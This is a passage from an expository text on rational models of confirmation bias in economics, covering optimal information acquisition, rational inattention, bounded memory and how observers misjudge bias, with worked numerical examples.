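In the adviser example, the agent asks once and then guesses. In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018), she can keep gathering information and switch between two sources as her beliefs change, but her payoff falls the longer she takes.

The source leaning toward A almost always publishes material favorable to A, but if B is true, it occasionally publishes conclusive proof of B. The source leaning toward B does the same with A and B swapped. Ordinary coverage is weak evidence, so as long as no proof appears, the agent's belief drifts slowly toward the position her source favors.

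This makes the words "confirming" and "contradicting" easy to confuse. An agent who believes A and follows the source leaning toward A mostly hears reports that support A, but the only conclusive evidence she could get from it is that she is wrong. She can find proof that she is right only by following the opposing source, which reports in favor of A only when the case for A is conclusive.

An agent with time for only one look should choose the like-minded source. Suppose her prior for A is 0.7, a correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one loses 1, a look costs 0.125, and a look finds proof 85% of the time if it exists. If she looks at the source leaning toward A, she will guess A unless she sees proof of B, and her chance of error is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. If she looks at the other source, she will guess B unless she sees proof of A, and her chance of error is 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105. The opposing source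 does worse because she must guess the less probable state whenever she finds nothing, which Che and Mierendorff call the "wrong default".

If she has time for two looks, she should start with the opposing source. She finds proof of A 60% of the time and stops. If she finds nothing, her belief in A falls to 0.26 and she looks at the same source again, guessing B if she still finds nothing. She is now wrong only 1.6% of the time, and she takes 1.4 looks on average. Her expected payoff after costs is 0.793. If she had started with the like-minded source, she would have stopped after one look, with an expected payoff of 0.785.

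Che and Mierendorff prove that the same pattern holds when she can search for as long as she likes. Each agent keeps to one of three plans. She guesses at once, follows the like-minded source until she is sure enough to guess, or follows the opposing source. Under the third plan, her confidence falls while no proof appears. Once she is undecided, she divides her attention equally between the sources, and her belief stays the same until one of them publishes proof.

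The best plan depends on her prior and on the cost of searching. In the table, a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, she doesn't discount the future, and proof takes one unit of time to arrive on average when she follows the source that can supply it. The table covers only priors of one half and above, because the plans for lower priors are mirror images.

| Cost per unit of time | Follows the opposing source | Follows the like-minded source | Guesses at once |
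|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| 0.20 | never | 0.50 to 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.50 or more | never | never | always |

The last column follows because she stops consulting the like-minded source once the rate at which she finds a mistake that way falls to the cost. When she believes A with probability *q*, that rate is 1 − *q*.

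The choice of source involves a tradeoff between speed and accuracy. At a cost of 0.10, an agent with a prior of 0.7 follows the opposing source and waits for proof, so she never guesses wrong but searches for 1.85 units of time on average. A more confident agent, with a prior of 0.8, follows the like-minded source and searches for only 0.76 units on average, but she guesses wrong 9% of the time.

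Che and Mierendorff apply this to voters and the news. Partisans read their own side's outlets, become more confident, and keep reading them until they make up their minds or come across proof that they are wrong. If the truth is on the left, some right-wing readers will find the proof and others will settle on the wrong answer. When news is informative enough to be worth a long search, moderates read the other side's outlets, become less sure, and end up reading both and learning the truth. This prediction is more specific than the claim that people generally like agreeable news. Che and Mierendorff also expect people to turn to like-minded sources as a deadline approaches, and they cite Stroud's finding that partisan news consumption rose as the 2004 US election neared.

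### The best possible signal

The agents so far choose from a fixed menu of sources. In Zhong's (2022) *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition*, the agent can design any flow of evidence, including a steady stream of weak clues. Her costs are higher the faster she reduces her uncertainty, and she discounts later payoffs.

Zhong proves that the agent should look for a rare signal that confirms what she already believes and is strong enough for her to act on at once. Until the signal arrives, she becomes less sure and looks for one that is rarer but more precise. For example, a firm comparing technologies should give the most promising one a hard test and adopt it if it passes. After each failure, the firm becomes more doubtful and makes the next test harder.

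The result comes from impatience. Suppose a payoff loses half its value for each year of delay. An answer that arrives after exactly one year keeps 0.5 of its value. An even chance of an answer now or in two years keeps 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 on average, although the expected wait is the same. An agent who discounts the future therefore prefers to gamble on timing. In Zhong's model, all ways of learning that reach the same final beliefs at the same rate of spending take equally long on average, so the agent prefers the one with the best chance of an early answer. Looking for proof of the more likely state gives her that chance. A stream of small clues makes the waiting time more predictable, so it is worth less to her.

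Impatience also explains why she looks for confirmation rather than contradiction. A confident agent expects a high payoff and loses a lot by waiting, so she accepts less precise signals that come more often. If no confirming signal arrives, she becomes less sure. She then has less to lose by waiting and needs a more precise signal to justify acting, so she moves toward rarer, more precise signals. If she looked for contradiction instead, the absence of a signal would make her surer and more impatient. She would want signals to come faster, but she would need more precise signals, which come less often, to keep the same quality of decision.

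Zhong shows how much this depends on the assumptions. If delay costs a fixed amount per day instead of shrinking the payoff, all these ways of learning are equally good. If the cost of information rises only in proportion to the speed of learning, the agent should learn everything at once and then act. The preference for one strong signal over a gradual flow of information holds for nearly any smooth cost of information, but the preference for confirmation does not. If precise signals are relatively cheap, an agent who is almost ready to act may prefer to look for decisive contradictory evidence, because if none arrives she soon becomes sure enough to act. Zhong uses this to explain why Che and Mierendorff's confident agents look for contradiction. They would prefer frequent, imprecise confirmation, but neither source offers it.

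"Confirmation" also has an unusual meaning here. The agent looks for evidence of the state with the higher payoff, which may not be the more likely one. Suppose she can choose a safe option or a risky one that pays more only if A is true. She should look for evidence of A even when she thinks B is more likely.

### Asking questions in order

*Optimal Inquiry* (Hu and Zapechelnyuk, 2025) gives another reason to check the most likely answer first. The agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost per question. She can ask any such question and can base each one on earlier answers.

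The main example is a doctor who can send a patient home, refer him to a specialist or send him to the emergency room. The case's difficulty and seriousness each run from 0 to 1. Compared with sending the patient home, a referral is worth 2 × difficulty − 1, and the emergency room is worth 2 × seriousness − 1. If questions were free, the doctor would send home exactly those patients who score below 0.5 on both.

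Now suppose each question lowers the doctor's payoff by 0.1 and most patients belong at home. Her best first question is whether both scores are below 0.55. If they are, she sends the patient home. If not, she asks which score is higher. A patient with a seriousness of 0.53 goes home because the emergency room would add only 0.06 to her payoff, less than the 0.1 she would lose by asking a second question.

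This happens because of a principle from data compression. A code is shortest on average when the most common messages get the shortest codewords, and an inquiry takes the fewest questions on average when the most likely decisions need the fewest. Because a likely decision takes few questions to reach, the doctor also accepts it in some cases where another would be slightly better. Hu and Zapechelnyuk call this confirmation bias, and compare it with the preference for signals favoring the prior that Nimark and Sundaresan derived in 2019. As each question takes more effort, the doctor asks fewer of them and eventually stops considering some options.

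The model fits a case that inspired it, in which a doctor gave a laxative to a patient who complained of constipation but had a condition needing specialist or emergency care. But under the model, mistakes are rational only with borderline patients, for whom getting the decision right isn't worth the extra question. The doctor would skip a question that could reveal a grave illness only by misjudging the probabilities or the stakes.

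### A version with quantum-style probabilities

In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026), information is free. An agent chooses between two hypotheses and wants only to minimize her chance of error. She chooses from a continuous range of sources that differ in how far they lean toward either hypothesis. With a prior of one half, she should choose a neutral source, and the surer she is of one hypothesis, the more her source should lean toward it.

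Brody and colleagues' model uses the mathematics of quantum probability. It represents beliefs by the square roots of probabilities and sources by matrices. Each source and each hypothesis has an angle, and the probability that a source gives a positive answer when a hypothesis is true is the squared cosine of half the angle between them. In this framework, the answers from two sources need not have a joint probability distribution, meaning that there may be no consistent set of probabilities for their combined answers.

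In the numerical example, the hypotheses are 45 degrees apart. An agent with a prior of 0.8 for A should choose a source that says A 99% of the time when A is true and 77% of the time when B is true. This source raises her accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84, while a neutral source would not raise it at all. The example closely resembles the adviser example, and for a single look the two are equivalent, because only the probability of each answer under each hypothesis matters. A range of ordinary advisers with the same error rates would therefore lead to the same choice. The quantum formula determines which error rates are available.

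Brody and colleagues also make claims about repeated looks. If *p* is her current belief, each look with the best source multiplies *p*(1 − *p*) by a constant, 0.85 in the example, whichever answer she gets. Her confidence therefore depends only on how many times she has looked, and the latest answer determines which hypothesis she favors, so she can forget the earlier answers. Starting from one half, her chance of error falls to about 5% after ten looks. This improvement is exponential, but an ordinary Bayesian who collects independent observations also gets that. The saving in memory is more distinctive, but it depends on this exact range of sources. Brody and colleagues use newspapers as their example, and someone can read two newspapers on the same morning, so it isn't clear why the newspapers' reports should lack a joint distribution.

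### Where the results differ

| Result | What a confident agent does | Does it require impatience? | Does it require a coarse source? | What happens if mistakes are very costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert and Suen | asks a like-minded adviser | no | yes | depends on which mistake |
| Che and Mierendorff | follows a like-minded source | no, but time must be costly | no, but each source has one kind of proof | she switches to the opposing source |
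| Zhong | looks for decisive confirmation | yes | no | she still looks for confirmation |
| Hu and Zapechelnyuk | checks the likeliest option first | no | yes-or-no answers | the bias shrinks toward zero |
| Brody and colleagues | chooses a source that leans her way | no | two possible answers | not covered, since all errors count equally |

Zhong's result requires the agent to discount the future. Che and Mierendorff's agent must also lose something by waiting, but a fixed loss per hour is enough. She can't adjust the strength or frequency of her signals, so her plans differ in average speed as well as predictability.

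The adviser example depends on coarse advice. If the agents with priors of 0.8 and 0.2 could read the study for free, neither would need an adviser, and Bayes' rule would move their beliefs in the same direction. So a summary that gives the strength of the evidence along with a verdict should weaken this reason for choosing like-minded sources. It would not weaken Zhong's reason, because Zhong's agent can already get evidence in any form she wants.

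Che and Mierendorff's result reverses when mistakes are serious enough. At a search cost of 0.10, the agent with a prior of 0.8 follows the like-minded source. If the difference between being right and wrong were ten times as large, she and everyone else with a prior between 0.5 and 0.989 would follow the opposing source. In the limit where no mistake is acceptable, everyone waits for proof.

In the adviser example, making both mistakes worse by the same factor doesn't change which adviser is best. But if wrongly guessing A is four times as bad as wrongly guessing B, the agent with a prior of 0.8 prefers the neutral adviser, as an undecided agent would. If it is sixteen times as bad, she prefers the adviser who leans toward B. By the same reasoning, a juror who thinks a defendant is probably guilty, but considers a wrongful conviction far worse than a wrongful acquittal, should listen most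 closely to someone inclined to acquit.

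## When attention and memory are costly

People often have more control over what they learn than a newspaper reader, who chooses her paper but not what its reporters investigate. An employer with a stack of applications can read each one closely, skim it, or look only at the applicant's last job. In the theory of rational inattention, the agent can design any signal she likes, but a more informative signal requires more attention. Her errors then lean toward her prior even though nobody has offered her a slanted source.

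The theory comes from the economist Christopher Sims, who wanted to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to news. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line that carries only so much per second. Sims gave the agent a fixed capacity, while later models often reduce the agent's payoff for each unit of information she uses, so she can take in more when more is at stake.

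### Measuring information by entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. If an agent gives state *k* the probability *p*ₖ, the entropy of her belief is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

With two states, entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the agent gives each a probability of one half. It is 0.61 when she gives one state a probability of 0.7, 0.37 when she gives it 0.88, and zero when she is certain. The information in a signal is the entropy of her prior minus the average entropy of her posteriors. Each unit of information lowers her payoff by λ.

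Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, justify this cost by supposing that the agent learns through yes-or-no questions, each at a fixed price. If she chooses her questions well, the expected number she needs is proportional to the fall in entropy. The doctor in Hu and Zapechelnyuk's model also pays per question, but she must ask whole questions about one patient at a time. The entropy cost fits better when an agent handles many similar cases and can spread her questions over them. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, defends the measure less by its axioms than by its success in the study of physical communication channels.

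An agent with this kind of information cost never wants a signal with more possible results than she has options. If two results led her to the same guess, telling them apart would add to her cost without improving her guess. To guess between A and B, she therefore designs a signal with two results, one recommending each guess. Suen's agents got only a verdict because their advisers reported nothing else, but this agent would choose to get only a verdict.

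### The choice formula

Matějka and McKay prove that the agent's choices follow a simple formula. In a state where option *i* pays *v*ᵢ, she chooses it with probability

$$P(i\mid v)=\frac{P_i\,e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

Here *P*ᵢ is how often she chooses option *i* overall, averaged over the states and weighted by her prior. When all the *P*ᵢ are equal, this is the logit formula, which economists have long used to describe noisy choices. Otherwise, she leans toward options that looked good before she learned anything, as if λ ln *P*ᵢ were added to each option's payoff.

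Suppose her prior for A is 0.7, a correct guess pays 1, a wrong one pays nothing, and λ is 0.5. Since e^(1/0.5) is about 7.39, the formula and Bayes' rule imply that A and B are each 7.39 times as probable when she guesses that option as when she guesses the other. The only beliefs that satisfy both conditions give A a probability of 0.88 when she guesses A and 0.12 when she guesses B, so she is 88% confident in either guess.

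Her posteriors must average to her prior, so she has to guess A 76% of the time (0.76 × 0.88 + 0.24 × 0.12 = 0.70). She is wrong in about 30% of the cases where B is true (0.76 × 0.12 ÷ 0.30) and about 4% of the cases where A is true (0.24 × 0.12 ÷ 0.70).

Her accuracy rises from 70% to 88%, at a cost of 0.12. A balanced signal, equally accurate in both states, would make her only 86% accurate at the same cost. The lopsided signal does better because B is the rarer state, and she saves attention by making more of her errors there.

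The price of attention changes both the size of her errors and how they divide between the states:

| λ | Confidence in her guess | How often she guesses A | Wrong when B is true | Wrong when A is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 71% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 76% | 30% | 4% |
| 1 | 73% | 93% | 84% | 3% |
| 1.18 or more | 70% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In this example, an outside observer who took in all the evidence would know the state. When B is true, he would see the agent's confidence in A rise from 0.70 to 0.88 in 30% of cases, which is a confirmatory belief pattern. But her belief in A averages 0.35 across all cases where B is true, so attention moves her toward the truth on average. This is not guaranteed in richer choice problems. *The Status Quo and Belief Polarization of Inattentive Agents* (Novák, Matveenko and Ravaioli, 2024) shows that when the agent can fall back on a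 status quo, even her average belief can move away from the truth.

Two such agents can also polarize. Suppose one has a prior of 0.7 for A, the other has a prior of 0.3, and their signals err independently. About 32% of the time, one ends at 0.88 and the other at 0.12, so the gap between them grows from 0.40 to 0.76.

In Vaccari's model, people who start with different priors usually end with different beliefs. Here, everyone with a prior between 0.12 and 0.88 ends with a belief of either 0.12 or 0.88. Within that range, a stronger prior for A only makes an agent reach 0.88 more often and 0.12 less often. An agent whose prior is already above 0.88 or below 0.12 acquires no information.

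### Hiring, pricing and an added option

*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) illustrates the theory with an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. To apply the numbers above to this case, suppose the employer believes that 70% of applicants from one group and 30% of those from another are good, and that a correct decision is worth 1 to her. She turns away 4% of the good applicants from the first group and 30% of the good applicants from the second. With a fixed test that was right 80% of the time, she would turn away 20% of the good applicants from each group.

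So her choice of what to examine widens the gap between equally good applicants. Maćkowiak and colleagues call this attention discrimination, and note that an agent's prior need not be correct for the theory to apply. A false prior distorts both what the employer examines and how she interprets what she finds. An employer who is wrong about the second group would still be making the best use of her time, given her beliefs.

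The theory also predicts underreaction. Take a manager whose ideal price change equals some change in market conditions, and who loses the square of any difference between the two. If she expects those changes to follow a normal distribution with variance σ², her price moves on average by a fraction

$$\xi=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

of the ideal change. With λ at 0.5, she makes 75% of the adjustment when the variance is 1, half of it when the variance is 0.5, and none when it is 0.25 or less. Maćkowiak and colleagues use the same logic to explain why firms respond more to shocks of their own than to shocks that hit the whole economy, which vary less.

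Matějka and McKay show that choices can also look inconsistent, because adding an option can make an existing one more popular. Suppose the state is either A, with probability 0.8, or B, and λ is 0.5. An agent can take 0.5 for certain or make a bet that pays 1 if B is true and nothing otherwise. Finding out which state holds isn't worth the attention, so she always takes the sure 0.5. Suppose she is then offered a third option that pays 2 if A is true and loses 2 if B is true. This gives her a good reason to find out, and if she finds evidence for B, she bets on B. She now makes that bet 20% of the time, although its payoff and chance of winning haven't changed.

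### How beliefs cluster over time

Nimark and Sundaresan (2019), in *Inattention and belief polarization*, study rational agents who repeatedly choose signals about the same question. They find that agents choose signals that are more likely to reinforce what they already believe (the confirmation effect). Agents also choose less informative signals as their beliefs become more precise, and once sufficiently sure, they choose signals with no information (the complacency effect).

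Together these effects divide people who started out identical. Early luck pushes some toward one answer and some toward the other. Each person then chooses signals that tend to support the answer she leans toward, and examines them less and less closely. Over time, their beliefs cluster at opposite extremes.

In the guessing example, suppose A is true, λ is 0.5, and many agents start by giving A a probability of 0.5, each considering only her current guess. After one signal, 88% give A a probability of 0.88 and 12% give it 0.12. If they face the same guess again, no one finds another signal worth getting, so the 12% stay wrong.

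Whether sure agents always stop looking depends on how the cost of attention is measured. An entropy cost depends on how much a signal reduces the agent's own uncertainty. A capacity cost depends on the signal's channel capacity, which is the most information it could convey to anyone, whatever their prior. A signal that is right 80% of the time has a capacity of 0.19. It conveys that much to an undecided agent, 0.07 to an agent whose prior is 0.9, and 0.008 to an agent whose prior is 0.99. The signal costs all three the same under a capacity cost, but under an entropy cost it costs the agent at 0.99 about 4% of what it costs the undecided agent.

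Nimark and Sundaresan prove that the complacency effect holds uniformly under a capacity cost but not under an entropy cost. Under an entropy cost, a signal becomes less useful as an agent grows more certain, but its cost also falls, and either effect can be larger. In the guessing example, usefulness falls faster, so the sure agent stops acquiring information.

The result is different for an agent whose payoff is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true state. For her, the value of a signal is exactly the expected fall in entropy. Each unit of that fall is worth 1 to her, so if it costs 0.5, she buys all the information available, whether her prior is 0.5 or 0.99. If she instead pays 0.5 per unit of capacity, a signal that reveals the state costs 0.35 at any prior. The signal is worth 0.69 to her at a prior of 0.5 but only 0.06 at 0.99, so she buys it at 0.5 and not at 0.99.

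This matters because permanent disagreement depends on complacency. If confident people kept getting good information, those who were wrong would eventually find out. An earlier version of the paper, Nimark's *Inattention and Belief Polarization* (2018), argues that a capacity cost is more natural in some settings. Reading an article is a plausible example, since it takes about as long whether or not the reader has made up her mind. The fixed reading cost in Vaccari's model works the same way.

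### How far to trust the theory

Designing an ideal signal is hard, and a person short of attention may not be able to do it. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the theory describes people *as if* they had solved the problem, and that it fits repeated decisions best. A manager who reads hundreds of applications learns which lines matter. A driver knows where to look for road signs, but when the car ahead blows a tire and spins, she probably won't pick out exactly the most useful facts. By this standard, the theory suits a habitual newspaper reader better than the students in the 1979 death penalty experiment, who encountered their two invented studies only once.

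A weakness of the entropy cost is that it depends on how probable the states are but not on how similar they are. If an agent must say which of two colors is more common among 100 balls, the entropy cost of telling 49 from 51 is no higher than that of telling 10 from 90, even though the first is harder for anyone who has to look at the balls. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, uses a cost that makes similar states harder to tell apart, as experiments on choice suggest they are. This weakness matters less when there are only two states. The agent's errors would still lean toward her prior under many other costs, though the figures of 30% and 4% are specific to the entropy cost.

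### Limits on storing and computing

Limited attention restricts what an agent takes in. She may also be unable to store that information, or find it costly to work out what it implies. Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, and Jehiel and Steiner (2019), in *Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints*, model limits on storage. Halpern and Pass, whose agents polarized after reading the same clues, model the cost of computing.

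| Model | What the agent chooses | What stays fixed | What an outside observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | how each signal changes her memory, and how to act on what she remembers | the number of memory states and the chance that the signals end | stickiness, confirmation bias, polarization |
| Jehiel and Steiner | which signals to act on and which to discard | she remembers one signal at a time | confirmation bias, slower answers that are less accurate, too much weight on rare events |
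| Halpern and Pass | an algorithm, including how much evidence it reads | the price of each step | first-impression effects, polarization, status quo bias |

### A memory with few states

Wilson's agent sees a long series of signals before choosing between two acts, and after each signal there is a fixed chance that the series ends. She can't keep a count of the signals because her memory has a fixed number of states, and at any time she knows only which state she is in. She chooses the best rule for moving between states. Wilson solves the problem as a game in which a different player controls each memory state in each period and all the players want the same thing.

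An example with three memory states, "A", "unsure" and "B", shows why the best rule looks stubborn. Each signal is right 80% of the time. The obvious rule is to move one step in the direction of each signal. In the long run, an agent who follows this rule guesses correctly 86% of the time. If she instead ignores 99 out of every 100 contrary signals once she is in "A" or "B", that rises to 94%.

Under either rule she is 16 times as likely to be in the correct end state as in the wrong one. The stubborn rule does better because it keeps her out of the "unsure" state, where she can only toss a coin. Too much stubbornness would be a mistake if the signals might end soon, because she would have little time to correct an early error.

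This rule makes first impressions count. Suppose two agents start in "unsure". The first sees a signal for A and then a signal for B, and the second sees them in the reverse order. Both almost always ignore their second signal, so the first agent ends in "A" and the second in "B". An agent with a perfect memory would end where she began, because the two signals cancel.

More memory helps a great deal. When agents are as stubborn as possible and the signals go on long enough, they are right 80% of the time with two memory states, 94% with three and more than 98% with four. In the *Supplement to "Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing"* (2014), Wilson proves that an extra state always raises the agent's payoff if information matters to her and the signals meet a condition involving the chance of stopping. So a person who can write down a tally has little reason to ignore most contrary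 news.

### Remembering only the last signal

In Jehiel and Steiner's model, the agent can draw as many signals as she likes but remembers only the latest. After each one, she either acts on it or forgets it and draws again, and she chooses how often to do each. In the basic version, she loses nothing by waiting.

In one example, an investor gains 1 if she invests in a good state, loses 1 if she invests in a bad state, and gets nothing if she doesn't invest. Her prior for the good state is 2/3, and each signal is right 90% of the time. If she acted on the first signal, she would be right 90% of the time in either state.

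She can do better by sometimes getting a second signal after a bad one. If the second signal is also bad, her decision doesn't change. If it is good, the two signals cancel, and the state is probably good because the good state was more likely to begin with. She would then want to invest, and she will, because the good signal is the one she remembers.

Two numbers determine how often she should draw again. One is *R*, the relative appeal of investing, which here equals the prior odds of 2. The other is *d*, which measures how well the signals separate the states and here equals (0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 81. Under the best rule, she is right with probability

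$$\frac{dR-\sqrt{dR}}{(d-1)R}\;\text{in the good state}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d-\sqrt{dR}}{d-1}\;\text{in the bad state}$$

or 93% and 85%. To reach these rates, she always acts on a good signal and discards about 35% of bad ones. She is then indifferent about second thoughts. When she is about to act on a bad signal, she has an 86% chance of being right, and she would have the same chance if she started again from the beginning.

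Like Wilson's agent, Jehiel and Steiner's discards evidence against her view *after seeing it*, whereas agents with costly attention take in less of it. Jehiel and Steiner distinguish three sources of confirmation bias: selective search, selective memory and selective interpretation. Their model covers the first two, so it doesn't explain why a rational agent would read a bad signal as a good one.

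Selective memory also improves her overall accuracy only slightly here, from 90% to 90.6%. With or without the confirmation bias she would do about equally well, so in this example there would be little pressure on anyone to learn the optimal rule. Jehiel and Steiner suggest that people come close to this rule through the familiar habit of double-checking their reasoning when they reach a surprising conclusion.

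In the model, slower decisions tend to be less accurate. An investor who takes long to decide has probably seen several bad signals, so the state is probably bad, and she makes more mistakes in the bad state. In the example, decisions made after one signal are right 91% of the time, and those made after two are right 87% of the time. By contrast, an agent who could add up her signals would usually gain from looking longer.

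Jehiel and Steiner use the same idea to explain why people give rare events too much weight. Suppose the chance of an accident is one in a million per flight if flying is safe and one in 100,000 if it is dangerous, and both states are equally likely. An agent who judges by the first flight she observes will almost always see a safe landing and will be right barely more than half the time. If she forgets nearly all safe landings and remembers the accidents, she can be right 76% of the time. This takes about 100,000 flights or more, but the basic model doesn't penalize waiting. If agents are impatient, the bias is milder but doesn't disappear. When the prior favors one state five to one and signals are 90% accurate, they find that agents stop discarding contrary signals only if a payoff loses more than about 29% of its value with each further draw.

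### A small price on each clue

Halpern and Pass's agent remembers every clue she reads but must pay for each one. How much this distorts her beliefs depends on the price. Suppose she starts undecided between two answers, each clue is right 75% of the time, and a correct guess pays 1. If a clue costs 0.05, she should stop as soon as one answer is two clues ahead, when she is 90% sure. If it costs 0.001, she should wait until one answer is six clues ahead, when she is 99.9% sure.

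When clues are cheap, only about one agent in 730 stops at the wrong answer. First impressions lead many people to false conclusions only when evidence is expensive relative to what is at stake, or when people stop gathering it sooner than they should.

The approach covers more than reading, because an algorithm's running time, its memory use or the difficulty of finding it may also lower the agent's payoff. In Halpern and Pass's simplest example, the agent can say whether a number is prime or pass. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing pays $1. Many people would pass on a large number, even though the answer follows from facts they already know and they only need to compute it.

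Halpern and Pass use the same cost to explain status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what one already has. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, newly hired professors chose them much more often than older professors, who were already enrolled in a plan. Someone with an acceptable plan can rationally decline to study the others, while a new employee has to study something. In some cases the bias was stronger when there were more alternatives. Halpern and Pass can account for this if the cost of starting to compare plans rises with the number of plans, so that fewer people start when there are many.

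## What "as if biased" means and who the observer is

In Vaccari's example, the agent High ends with a belief of 0.78, when all the evidence would have led her to 0.47. She is modeled as a Bayesian who maximizes her payoff, so Vaccari doesn't call her biased. She only looks "as if" biased to an observer who assumes she processed the whole signal. Vaccari concludes that in such cases the flaw may lie with the observer, who has neglected her incentives.

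High is unbiased by construction, though. A psychologist who meets a real person with a belief of 0.78 doesn't know how that person reached it. The person may have skipped, misread or distrusted some of the evidence, or taken it to mean something else.

### What the observer takes for granted

To say what High should believe, the observer needs to know her prior, what evidence she took in, and how strongly each piece bears on the question. If he judges her by her actions instead of her reported beliefs, he also needs to know her payoffs. A mistake about any of these can make a good Bayesian look biased.

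Vaccari's observer is mistaken about the evidence. He expects the two parts together to shrink High's odds on A to three eighths of what they were, but her odds grow by half. He concludes that she gave the contrary part no weight, which is true, but only because she never saw it. (Vaccari takes it for granted that observers can overlook costs in this way, and experimenters have tested whether people do.)

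An observer can also mistake old evidence for new. Suppose High read both parts last week and arrives at the laboratory with a belief of 0.47. Seeing them again shouldn't change her belief, but an observer who thinks they are new to her expects it to fall to 0.25 and records underreaction. Benoît and Dubra note that most people in Plous's nuclear experiment already knew about the false alarm, though presumably not all the details.

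If the observer is wrong about High's prior, the effect is similar. Suppose High reads everything and moves from 0.70 to 0.47, but the observer thinks she started undecided. He then calculates that she should have ended at 0.27, so he again records underreaction.

The observer needs to know the payoffs to infer High's belief from her choice. Suppose High has read everything and puts the probability of A at 0.47, and a correct guess of A pays 1.5 while a correct guess of B pays 1. She guesses A because it earns her 0.705 on average, while B earns 0.53. An observer who assumes that both guesses pay the same will infer that she still thinks A more likely than B, despite the evidence.

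An observer who knows that reading is costly can still misjudge someone if he gets her payoffs wrong. High is right not to read, because reading costs 0.1 and gains her only 0.02. If the observer thinks a correct guess is worth 10 to her instead of 1, he will calculate a gain of 0.22 and accuse her of avoiding bad news. He can just as easily make the opposite error. If he imagines costs that a person doesn't face, he will excuse her even when she read everything and got it wrong.

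Finally, the observer has to know what the evidence shows. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported that conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction came to believe the claim more. Benoît and Dubra object that the correction did not plainly deny the claim. It mentioned Saddam Hussein's decision to destroy known chemical weapons, and Nyhan and Reifler asked people whether Iraq had had weapons that he "was able to hide or destroy" just before the invasion. In a follow-up with a plainer correction and question, Nyhan and Reifler found no backfire. They offer other explanations for the different result, including that fewer Republicans believed in the weapons by then.

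### Friedman's "as if" and the observer's

An older use of "as if" in economics comes from Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). In a passage quoted by the economics website Evonomics, Friedman discusses expert billiard players. A theory that assumes they make "lightning calculations from the formulas" for the balls' paths predicts their shots well. Friedman didn't think that players make these calculations. He trusted the theory because people who couldn't somehow reach much the same result wouldn't be expert players. Economists still disagree about how to interpret the essay and whether its influence has been good, according to a later collection also called *The Methodology of Positive Economics*.

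Friedman credits the player with optimization that he doesn't perform, in order to predict his shots. The observer credits High with a bias that she doesn't have. Whether that matters depends on what he is trying to do, because calling her biased can amount to any of four claims:

- As a description, it means that her confidence in A rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on evidence that should have lowered it to 0.47. This is true.
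- As a prediction, it means that she will do the same next time the first part of a report agrees with her and the rest doesn't. This is also true, as long as reading costs the same.
- As an explanation, it means that she takes in contrary evidence and mishandles it. This is false.
- As a judgment, it means that she reasons badly. That depends on whether she should answer for evidence she chose not to read.

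Friedman begins the essay with a warning from the economist John Neville Keynes, who separated the study of what is from the study of what ought to be and blamed confusion between them for "many mischievous errors". The observer makes this kind of error when moving from description to judgment without checking the explanation.

The observer could even fit his explanation to the data. Suppose he assumes that High always reads both parts but takes a contrary costly part as support two thirds of the time. She would then end at 0.93 when she misreads it and at 0.47 otherwise, for an average of 0.78, which matches what he has observed. More detailed data would show that he is wrong, because his model never predicts an individual belief of 0.78. It also predicts 0.93 when both parts favor A, but High stays at 0.78. His model would also fail if the cost of reading changed, whereas Friedman's false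 account of the billiard player does no harm because it works wherever the balls lie.

The same standard applies to the rational models, including rational inattention, which Maćkowiak and colleagues defend much as Friedman defends the billiard theory. A model can fit someone's beliefs without showing that she weighed a gain of 0.02 against a cost of 0.1. She may have been bored and stopped at the right place by luck or habit.

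### An agent who misreads

The agent in *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) reads all the information she receives but misinterprets some of it. She starts undecided between A and B and receives a series of independent clues. When a clue contradicts the answer she currently favors, there is some chance that she takes it as support. She never mistakes a supporting clue for a contradicting one, doesn't know that she misreads anything, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

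Suppose each clue is right 75% of the time and she misreads half of the clues that contradict her. While she favors A, she will read a clue as supporting A 87.5% of the time if A is true and 62.5% of the time if B is true. A clue she reads as supporting A is therefore only 1.4 times as probable under A as under B, but she counts it as three times as probable. Any clue she reads as contradicting A does contradict it, so it deserves its full weight.

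Rabin and Schrag's observer is in a different position from Vaccari's. He knows about her bias but hasn't seen the clues, and he wants to learn from her beliefs whether A is true. Suppose she has had five clues and is 75% sure of A, because she counts three for A and two for B. He should give A a probability of only 60%. If he also knows that she has leaned toward A since the first clue, he should lower that to 40%, because some of the clues she counted for A probably favored B. Rabin and Schrag call this "wrongness", since her belief in A is now evidence for B. But if she leaned toward B at first and switched to A only after the fifth clue, he should give A 87%. She was probably misreading clues for A while she favored B, so she is now less confident than she should be.

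High's confidence needs no such correction. If her prior is sound, A is true in 78% of the cases where she stops at 0.78. An observer who knows when she chooses to read the costly part can also work out what she has seen. If her confidence is 0.86, he knows that the free part favored B and the costly part favored A.

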